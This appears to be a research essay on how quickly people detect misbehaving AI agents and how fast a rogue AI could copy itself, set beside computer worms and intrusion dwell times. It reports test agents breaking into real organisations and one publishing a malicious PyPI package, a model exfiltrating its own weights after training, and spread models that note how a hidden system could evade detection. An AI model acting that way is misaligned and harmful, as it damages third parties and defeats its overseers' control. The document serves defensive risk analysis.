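Anthropic's cases show how long an incident can last when nobody is looking for it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with a contractor, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into the systems of fictional companies. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

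The earliest of the three incidents dates from April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing old test runs. By the next day it had found all three incidents. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The earliest incident therefore went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it began. The search that uncovered the incident took two days. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

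One part of the response was much faster. In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. They could work that quickly because they look for malicious code no matter who wrote it. But 15 real systems had already run the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords it obtained there to get into more of the company's systems.

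Another of the attacks ended without anyone detecting it, because an experimental Claude model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, reached the same conclusion about a different target and carried on. Anthropic finds the newer model's behaviour somewhat encouraging, but warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had been told that everything it encountered was a simulation.

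### Australia and India

Later disclosures suggest that Anthropic's victims were not unusually careless. In September 2026, OpenAI apologised to Australia after its agents accessed four government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among the files an agent opened there.

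On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, announced that several AI developers had told it about similar cases. During research and testing, their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of those organisations had detected the access. A government official quoted in The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers. The official said the damage was fairly limited because the companies had found the activity in internal reviews and alerted the government in time.

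The agents' methods may explain why Hugging Face detected its intrusion and the Indian organisations did not. In India, the agents mostly used exposed passwords and keys, and a login with a valid password looks much like any other login. At Hugging Face, the agents also started with exposed passwords, but then ran their own code on the company's servers, which gave its security software far more to detect. The press reports on the Indian and Australian cases do not give the dates of the first unauthorised acts, so nobody can use them to calculate how long detection took.

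### Attacks directed by people

Agents working for human attackers are not rogue, but their victims face the same problem of noticing them. For about two weeks from late October, an attacker used an AI agent to try to steal credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. The attacker wanted access to leading models through Amazon's cloud. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that the agent began with a few probes and then, on 2 November, tried about 28,000 guessed addresses on Perplexity's systems. Perplexity's agent platform flagged the activity.

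Perplexity kept the agent out. Its security team then examined a server that the attacker had left open and found that the agent was inside two other companies. The team warned them on 4 November, while both intrusions were still under way. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the agent stole secrets from both. The agent may have operated quietly for days at the start, and the alarm came after it had become extremely noisy.

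Some attacks finish before anyone could realistically respond. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) summarises one that David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described on American television. He said that AI agents had broken into a client's systems, copied its data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems started failing. Nobody has independently verified the story. If it is accurate, a delay that would have been excellent in any other case here was about 19 times as long as the attack itself.

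Other reports from that autumn also describe faster attacks. Cert-In found that in criminal campaigns using AI agents against Indian companies, the time between entry and damage had dropped from days to hours. It added that attackers returned on a larger scale to victims who had repaired only part of the damage. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. That figure is how long the agents needed, so it doesn't show how long anyone took to notice them.

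### The lags side by side

The table also includes the test that the UK's AI Security Institute cut short in July 2026. A dash marks an interval or date missing from the accounts cited here.

| Case | First act | Who noticed | Detection lag | Time to stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, as seen by OpenAI | 26 May; again on 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 19 July | 54 days; 11.5 days from 8 July | 5.5 hours to the first stop; 10 days to the last known model version | 21 July |
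| The same agents, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-based alerts | Under 58 hours | Included in the 58 hours | 16 July |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | April | Anthropic, reviewing old records | 12–16 weeks | Tests halted on the first day of the review | 30 July |
| Claude's package on PyPI | — | PyPI's automatic checks | Under 1 hour | Included in the hour | 30 July |
| AI Security Institute test | July | The institute's staff | — | Under 1 hour | — |
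| Australian government websites | — | — | — | — | September |
| Indian organisations | — | AI developers, in internal reviews | — | — | 15 October |
| Perplexity (directed by a person) | Late October | Perplexity's agent platform | Up to about 2 weeks | — | 2 December |
| Kennedy's client (unverified) | — | Staff, after an outage | About 4.5 hours | Attack over in 14 minutes | — |

The times to stop are short mostly because the people who stopped the agents controlled the machines or the network. OpenAI could end its own tests, and Hugging Face could cut off its own servers. None of these organisations had to search the internet for copies of an agent or persuade another company to shut something down.

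Detection times varied widely, and they seem to have depended more on whether anyone was looking than on how sophisticated the attack was. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, but those break-ins went unnoticed the longest. The agents at Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws, and the company caught them within three days.

### How far the sample can be trusted

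The table's nine rows are a small sample, and two of them describe the same attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Most of the dates in the table come from companies' accounts of their own mistakes or successes.

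A larger problem is that the agents in the test incidents were trying to pass a test, not to survive. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere. The agents were also conspicuous. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server, filled a message board with tens of thousands of messages and kept attacking infrastructure that the company monitored. A system trying to avoid being shut down would have good reason to send less traffic, stay away from monitored services and stop once it had what it needed. If it was competent enough to do so, detecting it would take longer than the lags in the table suggest.

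The delays in noticing misbehaviour in these tests may overstate how long it would take to notice an agent misbehaving in an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual protections to measure what the models could do, and both say that the protections on their public products would have flagged or blocked much of this behaviour. The delays are less likely to be an overestimate for an independent copy on stolen hardware, which would run without a developer's safeguards and without a developer keeping its transcripts.

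Undiscovered cases also distort the average, especially for recent incidents. Suppose ten break-ins happened on 1 July, and people will find five after a week and the other five after a year. Anyone compiling a list in December would see five cases with an average lag of one week, but the true average would be about six months. A record like this can therefore show that some lags are long, but not that most are short.

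Anthropic's three incidents were nearly missing in this way. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had discovered its own part in that attack by following up an alert about something else.

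## How fast could a rogue AI spread?

How far a rogue AI could spread in a given time determines whether it matters if people notice it after eleven days or twelve weeks. The AI could copy its weights to new hardware, run more agents through someone else's service, or stay in one place and gain access to more systems.

A rogue AI would be hardest to stop if it copied its weights, but this is also the most expensive way to spread, because every copy needs a server powerful enough to run the model.

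Running more agents through a provider's service is much quicker, because the provider already has the model running. An agent with a valid account or a stolen key can start another agent by sending a request, so one agent could become hundreds within minutes. But providers limit how many requests an account can make and how much it can spend, so the number of agents would jump and then stay level until the system got another account. A doubling time describes this pattern badly. The provider can also end all of these agents at once if it knows which accounts they are using.

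A rogue AI needs hardly any extra compute to gain access to more systems. A single agent with the right administrator password can read or change thousands of machines. It is limited by how many systems it can reach that have a usable flaw or a password it knows, and by how much work each one takes. Sometimes it doesn't have to attack each system individually, as when 15 systems ran Claude's malicious PyPI package.

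A system could also combine these methods. An agent's controlling program could spread from machine to machine like an ordinary computer virus, with every copy sending its requests to one model hosted elsewhere. This would be fast, but all the copies would stop working if someone shut down that model.

### Copying a model with a trillion parameters

Kimi-K2-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published for anyone to download, has about one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In the version that vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* guide covers, each parameter takes up one byte, so the file is about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. (vLLM is a widely used program for running models.) Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, the transfer takes

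8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

A connection ten times as fast would cut this to 13 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need more than four and a half days.

The copy then needs somewhere to run. The whole file has to fit in the processors' fast memory, with room left for computation, and vLLM lists 16 of Nvidia's H800 or H200 data-centre processors as the hardware for this model. Storing the weights less precisely can reduce the number of processors needed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* uses eight H200s for a related model compressed in this way. Newer models can need more memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026), a rival chipmaker to Nvidia, ran it on eight of its MI355X processors. The cloud company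 Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's older H100s, and reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch.

If suitable servers were ready, a rogue system based on the one-terabyte model could therefore double roughly every two and a half hours. Ten doublings would take about a day and turn one copy into 1,024. Those copies would occupy more than 16,000 H200s, which would rent for about $2.1 million a day at one cloud company's October 2026 prices. The system would run out of servers long before copying time became a problem.

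Computer worms spread much more easily. Some are only a few hundred bytes long, so the whole program fits in one network packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet. The one-terabyte model is about 2.5 billion times as large as a 400-byte worm. A worm can also run on any machine with the flaw it exploits, even a cheap one, and every machine it infects can immediately start infecting others. The fastest worms are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a large model could copy itself, but a better guide to how quickly an agent's small controlling program could.

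### Paying for the copies

A system that pays for its hardware can grow only as fast as it can raise money. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H200 from $4.50 to $5.40 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new price, eight H200s, enough to run the compressed model, cost about $1,037 a day.

Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day in rent, and that starting another copy takes F dollars. Each copy saves r − c a day, so the number of copies grows by a fraction (r − c)/F every day. The doubling time is

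T = 0.69 × F / (r − c),

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If cloud companies close a fraction q of the system's accounts each day, and each closure ends one copy, the doubling time becomes

T = 0.69 / ((r − c)/F − q).

When q is larger than (r − c)/F, the number of copies shrinks.

The income is an assumption because nobody has measured what a rogue copy could earn. A "copy" here is one server running the model. It can serve many agents at once, and r is their combined income. The table assumes that starting a new copy costs 30 days' rent, about $31,100, to cover deposits, set-up and the time before it earns anything.

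| Income per copy per day | Doubling time, no closures | 1% of accounts closed a day | 2% of accounts closed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 22 days | 33 days | 63 days |
| $1,500 | 47 days | 142 days | Shrinks |
| $1,200 | 132 days | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| $1,000 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

When a copy's income is close to its rent, small changes in income greatly affect how fast the population grows. Cutting each copy's income by 40%, from $2,000 to $1,200 a day, makes the population take six times as long to double. Closing accounts is also effective, even when it is slow. The population stops growing if accounts last about 32 days on average when each copy earns $2,000 a day, or 67 days when each earns $1,500.

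The price of compute matters in the same way. At Nebius's September price, a copy earning $1,000 a day would have doubled every 132 days, but at the October price it would lose money. H200 rents had already risen 160% since January, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Cheaper processors are available, though. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, gives an August market price of $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, for which Nebius now charges $4.50.

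The 30 days' rent is the most questionable number. Cloud companies rent processors by the hour, so a system that found paying work immediately might need only three days' rent to start a new copy. That would make every doubling time in the "no closures" column a tenth as long, and copies earning $2,000 a day would double in number in a little over two days. Cloud companies would then have to close accounts within about three days to stop the growth.

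Competition should reduce a rogue system's earnings. Anyone can rent the same processors, run the same public model and sell its work without having to hide who they are, which tends to push prices down towards the cost of the hardware. A rogue system would also compete with its own copies as their number grew. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent on a commercial service costs $75 a day. At that price, the daily rent for one server would pay for about 14 agents, so a rogue system would save money by running its own server only if it kept more than about 14 agents busy on it.

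A rogue AI could spread faster through crime. A single theft of $1 million would pay to start 32 copies at once. Starting from one copy that earned $2,000 a day, reaching that number through legal work would take nearly four months. The copies would still need to cover their rent after the theft, and the theft would leave a trail for investigators to follow.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves. Its set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, covers obtaining weights and compute, getting a copy running and keeping it running. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

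UK AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified and, where possible, use simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. Models did best at obtaining money and compute and struggled with the later steps. A real system would have to complete every step undetected. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give people another chance to catch it. UK AISI therefore treats failure on the component tasks as good evidence that a model can't replicate by itself, but success on all of them would not prove that it can.

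Other researchers have tested the whole sequence at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) claimed that AI systems had already passed the "self-replication red line". But the researchers gave the system access to the machine it was to copy itself to, which removed one of the hardest steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) included that step. The researchers, who worked at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, instructed models to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working AI model on it.

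Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable model with a 119-gigabyte file that needs two H100s, refused in 62% of runs and succeeded in 19% of the others. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one older A100 processor, succeeded in 33%. Among models whose weights are secret, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying themselves.

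Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell along such a chain, from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the targets also differed.

If targets were unlimited and every copy made one attempt an hour, the number of copies would double in about four hours at a success rate of 19%, and in about twelve hours at 6%. Air and colleagues warn that copies could appear faster than security staff could deal with them by hand. They compare the 30 to 60 minutes with the security firm Mandiant's figure for how long companies take to detect an intrusion, a median of ten days.

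The comparison is alarming only if there are enough servers to break into. Air and colleagues gave the agents the address of each target, and every target had suitable processors, one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences. Few servers on the open internet have the right processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test how well a model could find them. Their experiment shows that the copying step can take less than an hour, but it gives no doubling time for the real world. For a system that has to cover its own costs, the income calculation is a better guide. At a doubling time of 22 days, the number of copies would grow by only about a third during a ten-day response.

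The tests also measure what models can do when people tell them to. UK AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others that comes closer to spontaneous replication. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had set up both the motive and the opportunity, so the experiment is evidence that such behaviour is possible, but only weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary use.

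### Does a hidden system need to spread quickly?

Pessimists can accept that copying is slow and expensive and still worry, because a rogue AI needs to spread quickly only if people are already trying to stop it. At the doubling times in the table, and if no copies were shut down, one copy earning $1,500 a day would become about 230 in a year. One earning $1,200 a day would become only about seven, but seven servers renting for a total of about $7,000 a day would be easy to overlook among a large cloud company's customers.

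A system small enough to stay hidden would have little power. Seven copies of the compressed model would run on 56 processors, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test. The system would spend most of its income on renting processors. Developers would also keep releasing better models, which defenders could use, while a hidden copy of an old model would fall further behind unless it could obtain or train a better one. Training a model takes much more compute than running one, so trying to do so would make the system much easier to detect.

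This reply holds up well for a system that would need many copies of itself to do harm, such as one trying to outproduce or outspend its opponents. It is weaker for a system that already has valuable access. An agent inside a leading developer might be able to alter the next model's training or read the company's security plans without making any copies, and the company would already be paying for its compute. The reply would also be weaker if developers stopped improving their own models for a long time while a hidden system kept improving itself. But both cases require much more than the ability to copy a file. Staying small would seriously limit a system on rented servers with no special access, and society might survive taking several months to detect it.

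### What open weights change

A rogue system based on a model with published weights doesn't need to steal them or send them from one machine to the next, because each new server can download them from a public site. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agents did this without being told to. A very large file transfer might expose the theft of secret weights, but it is a much weaker warning sign when the weights are public, because the download looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

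After publishing a model, a developer also cannot shut it down. UK AISI points out that people can disable any monitoring that is separate from the model, and that the developer cannot fix flaws in copies it does not host.

A rogue system based on a secret model could also use open weights by installing a public model on other machines and giving it instructions, much as Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. These weaker assistants might not cooperate, given how often the larger Qwen model refused. The original system also would not survive in them if it lost access to its own weights.

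Smaller public models reduce the hardware problem the most. Air and colleagues estimate that the A100 needed for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, which is less than $50 a day. They also note that models of this size can now fit on high-end consumer graphics cards, which adds gaming computers to the possible targets. The lower rent doesn't necessarily shorten the doubling time of a system that pays for its own hardware, because the doubling time depends on the ratio of income to rent, and a weaker model would probably earn less.

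At the end of 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The gap was shorter on Air and colleagues' test, where Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4 by May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4 came out. Defenders who see a new ability in a closed model may therefore have only a few months to secure exposed servers before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

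## What do computer worms and hidden intrusions show about response times?

No AI system is known to have spread across the internet by itself, so the best evidence on how people would respond comes from older threats. Outbreaks of worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without human help, show how people handle a fast, conspicuous threat. Cases of spies and criminals hiding inside computer networks show how long people take to notice slow, careful intruders.

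### How a worm grows

At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first computer worm to do widespread damage. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) puts the first public warning at 00:34 the next morning, about six and a half hours later. By a common estimate, the worm reached a tenth of the computers then on the internet. It was easy to notice because it kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. Programmers at several universities analysed it and had fixes ready within about a day. But the worm had clogged the network, so the first warning, which explained how to stop it, reached most people too late. Some sites had also disconnected for safety and could not receive the fixes.

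The worms of the early 2000s grew in a way that a short equation describes well. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it for a worm that picks internet addresses at random and attacks whatever it finds there. If i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, then

di/dt = K·i·(1 − i).

The left side is the rate at which the infected share, i, grows. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost none are infected. Growth is proportional to i because every infected machine searches for more. The factor 1 − i is there because some of the machines a worm finds are already infected.

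Early in the outbreak, 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/K hours. When half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of its finds are wasted. At 90%, nine finds in ten are wasted, and growth fades because the worm is running out of victims. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

i = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − h))),

where h is the time at which the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines.

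Staniford and colleagues estimated that each machine infected by the Code Red worm of 2001 initially compromised 1.8 others per hour. At that rate, a worm starting on one of about 360,000 vulnerable machines would need roughly 4.5 hours to reach 1% of them and another 2.5 hours to reach half. Most of the time available for a response therefore passes while the worm is still rare. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could remove this early phase by compiling a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets beforehand. The worm could then infect the vulnerable machines on the list within seconds.

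### Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that a security firm had made public on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The worm appeared on 12 July. Two researchers received records of its attacks the next day and worked through the night to analyse it. This first version spread slowly because a programming error made every copy try the same addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July and infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight, Universal Time, because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of each month.

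By the time of the main outbreak, people had known about the worm for six days and the patch had been available for 23. Getting hundreds of thousands of owners to install it was the slow part. Many were home users and small businesses who probably didn't know that their computers were running a web server. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen infected machines every day. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite widespread news reports that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

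Staniford and colleagues inferred a quicker response from the worm's slower growth in August, when K was about 0.7. They thought owners had fixed more than half the vulnerable systems in the 11 days between the outbreaks. The direct survey is better evidence, and the August outbreak still reached about 275,000 machines on its first day. Patching a machine also slows the worm's spread to the others, because K depends on how many vulnerable machines there are to find.

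### Slammer

Slammer's doubling time was far shorter than any human response time. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. Code Red had to wait for each machine it contacted to reply, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

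*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each copy of the worm initially infected about seven machines a minute, and gave the doubling time as 8.5 seconds. That figure is the average time a copy took to find one victim, and exponential growth at the same rate has a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, which takes just over 16 doublings from a single machine, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds each.

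At that rate, stopping the worm after one minute would have left about 130 infected machines, and stopping it after two would have left about 18,000. In reality, growth slowed after the first few minutes because the copies were competing for the same overloaded connections, and the worm took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines.

Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. Blocking it was easy because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. The blocks relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, and responding within half an hour would not have changed the number of machines infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast would have to be automatic.

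Slammer had no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. People noticed the worm because of that traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later paper by the same researchers, warned that a worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes would probably have taken hours or days to identify, and some of the infected machines might never have been found. Nobody found out who wrote Slammer or where it started.

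### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017, using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and encrypted victims' files for ransom. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to turn patients away. That afternoon, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, which he registered for about $10. This stopped the worm about seven hours after it first appeared, because it was written to shut down if the address responded. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the address.

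The main piece of luck was that the worm had an off switch. Hutchins routinely registered addresses that malicious programs try to contact as part of his job, because this lets researchers count infections. The switch did not remove the worm from infected machines or protect them from versions without the switch. In August 2018, a variant halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

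NotPetya, which came six weeks after WannaCry, had no such switch. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program and released it on 27 June 2017. It could spread through a company's network within minutes. It exploited unpatched flaws and also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it reach patched ones too. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion.

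Nobody stopped NotPetya in time to matter, and in most networks it spread until it had reached every machine it could. But the attackers had been sending out updates containing a backdoor since at least April, so defenders had about ten weeks to find it before the attack. Measuring response time from the first encrypted file would leave out nearly all of that period.

### Conficker

The Conficker worm surfaced on 21 November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. Its unknown creators could send it new instructions through a changing list of web addresses that infected machines checked. A group of security firms, researchers and internet registries worked out the list in advance and took over the addresses. This technique, called sinkholing, makes infected machines contact the defenders instead of the attackers.

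The first versions of Conficker generated 250 addresses a day. After defenders began to block them, its creators released a version that generated 50,000. DomainTools reports that Conficker also turned off Windows' automatic updates and security software. Later versions blocked connections to security companies, and the Honeynet Project found that machines could be reinfected after they had been cleaned and restarted.

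The defenders won the contest for control and the worm's creators abandoned it, but removing it from infected machines was much harder. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the defenders took over the addresses. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, according to a passage from the study quoted in the forum thread *vintage botnets* (2015). At that rate the number halves every 18 months, and a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

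The Register (2015) reports that the researchers found no evidence that national clean-up programmes in countries such as Australia, Germany and Ireland had sped up the removal of Conficker. Some of the decline in infections may have come from people replacing old computers. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth the effort of removing. That would be reasonable if Conficker were the only danger, but about 284,000 of the infected machines also had GameOver Zeus, a program used to steal banking passwords.

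Counts like these are approximate because internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so one machine can be counted several times. During Code Red's August outbreak, Moore and colleagues recorded about two million infected addresses in two weeks, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten-minute period.

### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Volt Typhoon

Hidden intrusions reverse the problem. Defenders have months to act but may not know that there is anything to act on.

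SolarWinds sold software that companies and governments used to manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had been inside the company's systems since at least September 2019, and in March 2020 they began sending its customers an update containing a backdoor. About 18,000 customers installed it. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and it shut itself down if it found certain security tools. The hackers then chose about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies to target further.

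The security firm FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign in December 2020, almost nine months after the first malicious updates, while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The US Department of Justice had noticed suspicious traffic from its SolarWinds server in May, but the investigation that followed did not uncover the wider campaign. After FireEye's discovery, Microsoft and others took over the web address that the malicious update depended on and used it to disable the malicious code. This shut down only the original backdoor, and the hackers had already installed others at the most valuable targets.

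XZ Utils is a small file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, pressed the tired maintainer to accept help. (An AI agent tried a similar tactic in the case the AI Security Institute reported in 2026.) In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its creators take over many servers.

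Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March, 34 days after its release. He had noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and investigated until he found the cause. By then the malicious version had reached mainly test editions of Linux, so few important servers were running it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. In 2025, researchers found dozens of packaged copies of the malicious version still available for download.

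Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American power, water, transport and communications systems. Microsoft and several governments exposed the group in May 2023. US agencies later reported that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They think it was preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict, because the systems it chose had little value for ordinary espionage. The group mostly logged in with real passwords and used the tools already on each system, so it left little malicious software to detect. In December 2023, the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of American routers that the hackers were using to disguise their traffic, but a router could be infected again if its owner restarted it without fixing the vulnerability.

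The table sets these cases beside the worms.

| Case | Spread | Time until detection | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 10% of the internet within hours | 6.5 hours to the first public warning | Fixes shared between universities | Little |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 machines in 14 hours | 1 day for the first version | Its own timer, then patches | Monthly outbreaks |
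| Slammer, 2003 | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Minutes | Traffic blocks and patches | Stray infections for years |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of machines within months | Days or less | Defenders took over its addresses | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 machines in days | Hours | Hutchins registered its address | Variants, including one that hit TSMC in 2018 |
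| NotPetya, 2017 | Whole company networks in minutes | About 10 weeks for the hidden entrance | It ran out of reachable machines | Destroyed data |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 18,000 customers over several months | Almost 9 months | FireEye's investigation | Other entrances at some victims |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Mainly test editions of Linux | 34 days | Freund's investigation | Old copies online in 2025 |
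| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | Selected infrastructure | At least 5 years for some victims | Searches by victims and governments | Unknown |

### How long intruders stay hidden

Because individual cases could be unusual, the table shows the median dwell time, in days, across many cases. The figures come from the annual *M-Trends* reports by Mandiant, a company now owned by Google that investigates break-ins, and are the longest series of such statistics. The table lists them by the year in which Mandiant investigated, and each report appears the following year.

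| Year | All victims | Found it themselves | Told by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | — | — |
| 2012 | 243 | — | — |
| 2013 | 229 | — | — |
| 2014 | 205 | — | — |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
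| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures in the last column leave out victims who learned of the break-in from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. Earlier editions counted them among those told by someone else, and this change probably explains much of the jump from 13 to 26 days.

The median time before an intrusion was detected was 416 days in 2011, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018), and had fallen by almost 98% by 2023. Detection became much faster, but the share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose only from 47% in 2015, as IKANOW reports, to 52% in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In 2025, outsiders such as the police or another company told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. Outsiders' warnings came after a median of 25 days, compared with nine days when victims found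 the intrusion themselves, according to longform.social.

Dwell times have fallen partly because more attackers now reveal themselves, as they do when they encrypt a company's files and demand money. Intelligent CIO Europe already noted in its summary of the 2018 figures that ransom attacks and other immediately visible attacks were becoming more common. In 2025, victims learned of the attack from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases. A short dwell time in such cases means that the attack has finished, so it is poor evidence that defenders have become faster.

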